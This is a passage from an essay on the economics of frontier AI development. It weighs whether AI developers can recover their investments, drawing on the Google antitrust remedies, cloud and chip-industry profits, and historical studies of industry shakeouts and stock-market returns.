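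Google can therefore keep paying to be the default, but its contracts can't be exclusive or make payment depend on keeping the placement for more than a year. These limits also cover Gemini, its AI app. Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data from its web index, and some data on how people use its search engine. Mehta refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment that December, calls AI a "formidable nascent threat" to search engines. It explains that the remedies extend to AI so that Google can't carry its dominance in search over to AI.

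The evidence that AI was weakening Google was mixed. Cue told the court that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had raised the number of Google searches in the United States by 1.5–2%, and people who wanted to buy something, for whose searches advertisers pay most, still mostly used search engines. A commentary in Tech Policy Press criticises the ruling for leaving in place the payments at the centre of the case.

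Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to reverse the monopoly finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). State governments want the court to ban Google's payments for default status and argue that Google could otherwise use its illegal gains to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

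### Three cloud companies and falling prices

Amazon began renting out computing over the internet in 2006, and Microsoft and Google followed. They have competed on price ever since. In March 2014 Google cut its prices by about a third for computing and two-thirds for storage. Amazon announced large cuts the next day, and Microsoft did the same within a week.

Cloud computing is profitable despite the price cuts. In 2025 Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $45.6 billion on revenue of $128.7 billion, or 35 cents per dollar. Google's made $13.9 billion on $58.7 billion, or 24 cents. Microsoft, the second-largest seller, does not publish a separate profit figure for its cloud platform, Azure.

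These profits are net of depreciation, so unlike Anthropic's inference margin they already allow for the cost of the equipment. Amazon's cloud division made $39.8 billion in 2024 and had about $156 billion of assets at year-end, which implies a pre-tax return of roughly 26%, well above a 10% cost of capital. Amazon therefore earned an excess return in a market with two other very large sellers. This is the strongest historical evidence against the claim that only a monopoly can repay heavy investment in computing.

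Narayanan and Kapur attribute the cloud companies' success to features they share with software businesses. A customer that uses a database available only on Amazon's cloud has to rebuild part of its application before it can leave. Many customers also promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. Cloud companies also charge for moving data out. At 5 cents a gigabyte, for example, moving a million gigabytes costs $50,000. In 2024, as a European law on switching cloud providers approached, all three companies dropped this fee for customers leaving altogether, but rebuilding the applications remains expensive.

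Cloud computing supports the weak form of the monopoly claim, since each seller has enough market power to charge more than its running costs. The cloud market is also close to the Cournot competition that Amodei predicts for AI.

Amodei's comparison leaves out how long Google, the third seller, had to wait for a profit. Its cloud division lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and did not report its first yearly profit until 2023. Google could pay for those losses from its profits on search advertising, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. Frontier developers also have to replace their whole product every few months, while a cloud customer can use the same storage service for ten years.

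The profits may not carry over to AI computing either, since CoreWeave's results suggest that renting out AI chips is much less profitable. As AI takes up more of the cloud companies' investment, their returns could fall even if their older services stay as profitable.

### TSMC and memory chips

TSMC has few real competitors left in making the most advanced chips. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, did so in 2018. A new factory costs tens of billions of dollars, but money is not the only barrier. Samsung and Intel also spend heavily and buy many of the same machines, and they have not caught up.

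TSMC's advantage comes largely from what its engineers have learned about making those machines work together. Suppose a chip needs 1,000 manufacturing steps and one faulty step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, about 90% of the chips will work, but at 99.9% only 37% will. A competitor with the same equipment and the lower success rate would spend about two and a half times as much on each working chip. It could narrow the gap by making more chips, but customers have little reason to order from the company with more failures.

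Makers of memory chips have similarly expensive factories but much less control over prices. Industry standards make one company's ordinary memory chips nearly interchangeable with another's, so a computer maker can switch suppliers easily. A TSMC customer, by contrast, designs its chip around TSMC's process, so moving to another manufacturer would take many months and a costly redesign.

The 2023 downturn hit memory makers much harder than TSMC. TSMC's gross margin fell from 59.6% in 2022 to 54.4% in 2023. At Micron, an American memory maker, it fell from 45% in the 2022 financial year to −9% in the 2023 financial year. Micron's revenue halved from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, and it went from a net profit of $8.7 billion to a net loss of $5.8 billion.

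Memory makers had already been through several collapses of this kind. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, which left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with most of the market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. All three still lost money on memory in 2023. Even three large sellers can therefore end up in a price war if their products are interchangeable and they have built too much capacity.

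Even so, Micron made a combined profit of about $2.9 billion over those two years, or 6 cents per dollar of revenue, and memory became scarce and profitable again during the AI boom. When only a few companies sell a near-commodity, they may recover their costs over a full price cycle if they survive the worst years. Micron owned its factories and had saved money in good years, but a developer that has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers might run out of cash before prices recovered.

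### Which of these advantages AI developers have

AI developers have nothing like Bell's patents. Google did not stop rivals from building on the transformer, a language model design that its researchers introduced in 2017 and that Mehta describes as the backbone of modern systems. Developers now keep more of their methods secret, but secrecy doesn't stop a rival from using the same idea if it discovers it independently, as a patent would. Bell had about 15 years without legal competition, while open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced ones.

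Default placement mostly favours companies that already own popular products, as Google does. Google also has agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote Gemini. OpenAI has partnerships with Apple and Microsoft, among others. The AI search company Perplexity persuaded Motorola to install its app on new phones, but not on the home screen.

So far, the default has mattered less for chatbots than it did for search. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the American market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini, even though Google controlled far more of the places where people start looking for information. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million.

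OpenAI's 85% was also slightly more than Google's share of search in 2009, so Mehta's description of AI as highly competitive fits the race to build better models and the market for business customers better than it fits consumer chatbots at the time. But OpenAI has not turned its lead into profits like Google's. Google earns money from users who pay nothing because advertisers want to reach them, and answering a search costs it very little. Most of ChatGPT's users also pay nothing, but OpenAI has to pay for more computing to answer them. Its lead has also been shrinking.

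Switching costs are the most promising source of market power for developers, although there is still little evidence that developers have such power. Many customers mostly use one model, perhaps out of loyalty or habit, or because testing a replacement takes time and money. Products that might be harder to leave, such as AI agents that know how a team works, are too new to have been through a long period of plentiful computing and falling prices. If they become as hard to leave as a cloud company's database, several developers could earn good returns at once, as the cloud companies do.

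AI developers have know-how that is hard to acquire, since only a handful of companies have reached the frontier despite the enormous sums available. But it has not given any of them a lead like TSMC's, as xAI and Meta showed by catching up. Researchers can also take much of what they know to a new employer, while TSMC's knowledge is spread across thousands of engineers and tied to particular factories. If AI begins to do most of the research, a developer might keep more of its knowledge inside the company, and a lead could last longer.

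## What studies across many technologies find about who gained

Both sides of the argument about AI can cite a past technology that supports their view. Most investors in railways and optical fibre were disappointed, while investors in Microsoft and Google became rich. Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on selected examples by studying a whole economy, every company that entered an industry, or every share on the American stock market.

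### The innovators' share

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gain from new technology in American business between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

Nordhaus could not observe this share directly, so he inferred it from how prices and profits changed as productivity rose. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90. If the price also falls by $10, customers get the whole saving, and if the price doesn't change, the innovator keeps it. In the American data, prices fell almost as fast as costs. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the saving at first, or 70 cents of the $10, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20%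 a year as others caught up.

Customers go on benefiting long after the innovator's extra profit has gone, so the innovator's share of the total gain is much smaller than 7%. In a simplified version of the calculation, the innovator first keeps a share α of a permanent saving, that profit shrinks at a rate λ, and r is the discount rate for future income. The innovator's share of the total is then

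α × r / (r + λ)

With Nordhaus's two figures and a discount rate of 9%, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2%. If the profit shrank at a rate of 100% a year, as it might for a frontier AI model, the share would be 0.6%. But a developer that kept half the saving at first, and lost its advantage at Nordhaus's slower rate, would get about 16%.

Even a 2.2% share of the gain can repay investors if the gain is large enough. Suppose an invention costs $10 billion and saves customers $100 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 9%, the savings are worth about $1.1 trillion today, and 2.2% of that is about $24 billion. The inventor more than doubles its money, even though customers keep almost all of the savings. If the invention had cost $30 billion, the inventor would have lost money.

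If investors keep only 2.2% of the gain from a technology, the gain has to be about 45 times their investment for them to earn it back. For a $4 trillion investment in AI, the gain would have to be worth about $180 trillion, or $16 trillion a year forever, which is about 15% of today's annual world output. This calculation ignores the cost of replacing the chips.

This test is too harsh, though, because Nordhaus counted only profit above a normal return on investment. Innovators who recovered all their costs and earned exactly their cost of capital would have a share of zero by his measure. His estimate is evidence that excess returns are small on average, but it doesn't show whether AI companies will recover their costs.

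An average for the whole economy also doesn't show how much individual companies like Microsoft earned, and the data end before Google made most of its money. Some of the productivity growth came from public research and better education, which no company could have charged for, so leaving that growth out would make the innovators' share larger. Official statistics also miss many benefits of new products, and counting those would make their share smaller.

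Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gain. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the 2004 paper, says in its summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, that investors in the dot-com boom may have overestimated how much innovators could keep.

### From hundreds of companies to a few

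The economist Steven Klepper traced when companies entered new industries, where they came from and when they left. In *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (1997), Klepper and Simons studied the US car, tyre, television and penicillin industries. Each attracted many producers and then went through a shakeout in which most disappeared. The figures below come from Klepper's *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*.

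| | Cars | Tyres | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers at the peak | 272 | 278 | 105 |
| Producers decades later | 9 | 43 | 21 |
| Early entrants that became leaders | – | 11 of 105 (1901–11) | 7 of 72 (1946–48) |
| Later entrants that became leaders | – | 5 of 406 (1912–25) | 1 of 84 (1949–57) |

Fewer companies made penicillin. A wartime advertisement in the National Library of Medicine's *Making Yellow Magic* mentions 21 that the American government had chosen to make the drug. Hünermund, Schmidt-Dengler and Takahashi (2014) point out in *Entry and Shakeout in Dynamic Oligopoly* that shrinking demand doesn't explain the later shakeout, because output rose and prices fell.

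Klepper attributes the shakeouts to large companies' advantage in research. Suppose a better way of moulding tyres costs $1 million to develop and saves $1 per tyre. A company that makes 5 million tyres a year gains $4 million in the first year, while one that makes 500,000 loses $500,000. The larger company develops the method, cuts its prices and grows, which makes its next research project even more worthwhile. Eventually newcomers can't catch up, and the smaller companies leave the industry. In tyres and televisions, the leading companies produced nearly all the major innovations.

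AI developers have the same incentive, but the process did not end in monopoly in these industries. In 1930, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler together had more than 80% of the American car market, and four companies had more than 70% of the tyre market. This is closer to Amodei's forecast of three or four AI developers than to a single winner.

Economists disagree about what causes shakeouts. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, trace the one in tyres to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which made it efficient to produce on a much larger scale. Companies that failed to adopt it had to leave. In Hünermund and colleagues' model of the penicillin industry, companies also take one another's plans into account. Some enter early partly to discourage rivals, and once the industry is crowded, each stays in the hope that others will leave first.

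These explanations favour different AI companies. If research gives larger sellers a growing advantage, OpenAI and Anthropic should be hard to catch. If the outcome depends on who can bear losses longest, Google and Meta have the advantage because they earn so much from advertising. A single invention could help whichever company adopts it first.

Companies that were not first also sometimes became leaders in earlier technologies. Many early leaders came from related businesses, as radio makers did in television, where the larger and more experienced ones lasted longer. Google and Meta entered AI from a similar position. In cars and semiconductors, people who left established companies founded many of the later leaders, including Intel. Former OpenAI employees similarly founded Anthropic.

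Klepper treats lasers as an exception to the usual pattern. Surgeons, factories and telephone companies need different kinds of laser, so one company's research could not easily improve the products for all of them. AI models have so far been much less specialised.

He also describes cars, tyres, penicillin and televisions as "extreme cases", so they are better evidence of how a severe shakeout works than of how often one happens. But the pattern also appears in personal computers. The Open University's *Live fast, die young* shows that the number of American makers peaked at 286 in 1987, then fell much as the number of car makers had after 1909.

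### Forty-six companies and half the gains

An industry can reward its investors as a group while most of its companies fail. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) compares shares in 29,081 companies listed on the American stock market with one-month Treasury bills, which are very safe short-term loans to the American government. From 1926 to 2025, shareholders gained $91 trillion more than they would have earned from the bills. Half of that came from 46 companies, and all of it came from 1,082, or 3.7% of the total.

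About 59% of the companies did worse than Treasury bills and cost their shareholders a combined $10.7 trillion. Another 37% did better than the bills, but their gains only offset those losses, so the whole net gain came from the remaining 1,082 companies.

Treasury bills are also a low standard. They returned 3.3% a year over the century, compared with 10.1% for the stock market. A company that returned 6% a year would count as creating wealth, even though most investors would require more for the risk. More than 59% of companies must therefore have failed to give shareholders a normal return. Only 28% of shares beat the wider market over their lifetimes, according to figures from the study reported in the newsletter Public Markets.

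The five companies that created the most wealth were Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon, which together accounted for 21.4% of the total. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon compete with one another in cloud computing, so wealth creation can be this concentrated without a monopoly in each market.

Small differences in yearly returns also compound into large differences in wealth. The tobacco company Altria returned 16.5% a year over the century, and Vulcan Materials, which sells crushed stone, returned 14.0%. A dollar in Altria grew to $4.4 million, almost nine times as much as a dollar in Vulcan. An AI developer whose lead lasts only months would have to renew it many times to produce a similar result.

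The gains have become more concentrated recently. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 companies accounted for half of the net gain, and Nvidia alone accounted for 9.3%, or about $4.5 trillion. Gains are concentrated globally as well as in America. Bessembinder found that 2.4% of companies worldwide produced all the net gains from 1991 to 2020, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*.

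One large success could pay for an investor's many failures in other AI companies. Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of ten developers. Nine fail and the tenth becomes worth 25 times as much, so the original $1,000 becomes $2,500. Putting the whole $1,000 into one of the ten at random would give the same average result, but with a 90% chance of losing everything.

Spreading the money does not protect an investor who has paid too much for the whole group. If the successful developer rises only eightfold, the ten investments return $800 and the investor loses 20%. The investor also has to own the winner, which might be a chip supplier, an application company or a developer that nobody has founded yet. *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bessembinder stresses the "big distinction" between identifying the best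 stocks afterwards and identifying them beforehand.

### Is AI the start of a wave or the end of one?

The economist Carlota Perez has a theory of why investors can lose heavily on a technology that later transforms the economy. She divides each technological revolution into an installation period and a deployment period. During installation, investors pay for experiments and new infrastructure, often in a bubble. Deployment begins after a turning point, which may include a crash. Ordinary businesses then adopt the technology, and governments develop rules for it. The companies that benefit from the infrastructure may not be the ones that paid for it, as happened with the later users of cheap fibre.

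Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. The latest is the computing revolution, which began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. She considers AI an important part of that revolution rather than the start of a sixth, and compares AI to plastics, which transformed many industries midway through the age of mass production. She also says new monopolies or oligopolies typically appear around the middle of a revolution.

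The retired venture investor Jerry Neumann applied her theory to AI in a 2025 essay for Colossus, but he places AI at the end of the computing revolution. He argues that start-ups make fortunes early in a wave because established companies don't anticipate them. Large computer makers ignored the personal computer in the 1970s, which gave Apple time to grow. Nobody overlooked generative AI, so its developers faced intense competition almost immediately.

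Neumann compares AI to container shipping. Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship in 1956. Packing goods into standard boxes saved so much time and labour that by about 1965 every large shipping line was entering the business. The lines built too many ships, fought a rate war and then merged or formed cartels. Retailers such as IKEA and Walmart gained more from cheap shipping than most shipping investors did. Neumann expects that the largest technology companies will own the few remaining AI developers and that consumers will get most of the benefit.

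In 2025 he advised anyone who had not already invested in a model developer not to bother. Anthropic was worth $183 billion that September. Anyone who followed his advice missed a roughly tenfold rise, based on the valuation investors later expected at its flotation and before allowing for new shares. Relying on a historical comparison to decide what to buy can therefore be expensive. The rise does not refute his forecast about how the industry will end up, though, because a share price can climb for years before competition reduces profits.

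Other writers use Perez's theory to reach different conclusions. Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* places AI at the centre of a new wave, while Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) leaves the question open. An investor early in a new wave might reasonably back many start-ups, whereas one at the end of an old wave should look for businesses that will use cheap AI. Investors can't use the theory to make that choice if nobody can tell which phase it is.

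Phases are much easier to date afterwards, because even the peak of a bubble is visible only once prices have fallen. Elapsed time doesn't settle which phase we are in either, since the computing revolution has, according to Perez, already lasted much longer than earlier ones.

Neumann writes that AI could begin a new wave if experiments became cheap enough for anyone to train a language model on a laptop and use it without permission. So far, AI only partly meets this test. Volunteers already adapt open-weight models on ordinary computers, but training a frontier model from scratch still costs billions of dollars.

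### The difficulty of learning from past winners

About 97% of the car makers operating in 1909, when their number peaked, later disappeared as independent producers. Some sold themselves to a survivor, so their investors did not necessarily lose everything. Most people remember Ford and have forgotten nearly all the others, and someone who looked only at the survivors would conclude that cars were a wonderful early investment.

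Bessembinder reduces this survivorship problem by including companies that later left the stock market, but his data omit companies that were never listed, including many failed start-ups. They also omit the gains of investors who backed a company before it was listed. Klepper's records include private companies, but they show how long a company lasted rather than what its investors earned.

The choice of technologies creates a similar problem. Railways, electricity and computers appear in these histories because they changed the world, while few people study expensive technologies that never became useful. Comparing AI with the famous cases assumes that AI will succeed. Perez has only five revolutions to work with, and she identified their phases after most of them were over. Earlier revolutions also helped cause later ones, so they aren't five independent tests of her theory.

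Investors' returns depend on when they buy and at what price, so even a perfect comparison would not tell them how much they will earn. According to Neumann, the shipping magnate Daniel Ludwig bought shares in McLean's company at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them at $50 in 1969, a return of about 56% a year. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds bought the whole business in 1969 and was disappointed, although it had correctly judged, as Ludwig had, that containers would transform shipping. Returns could differ just as much between Anthropic's early investors and those who bought at its flotation.
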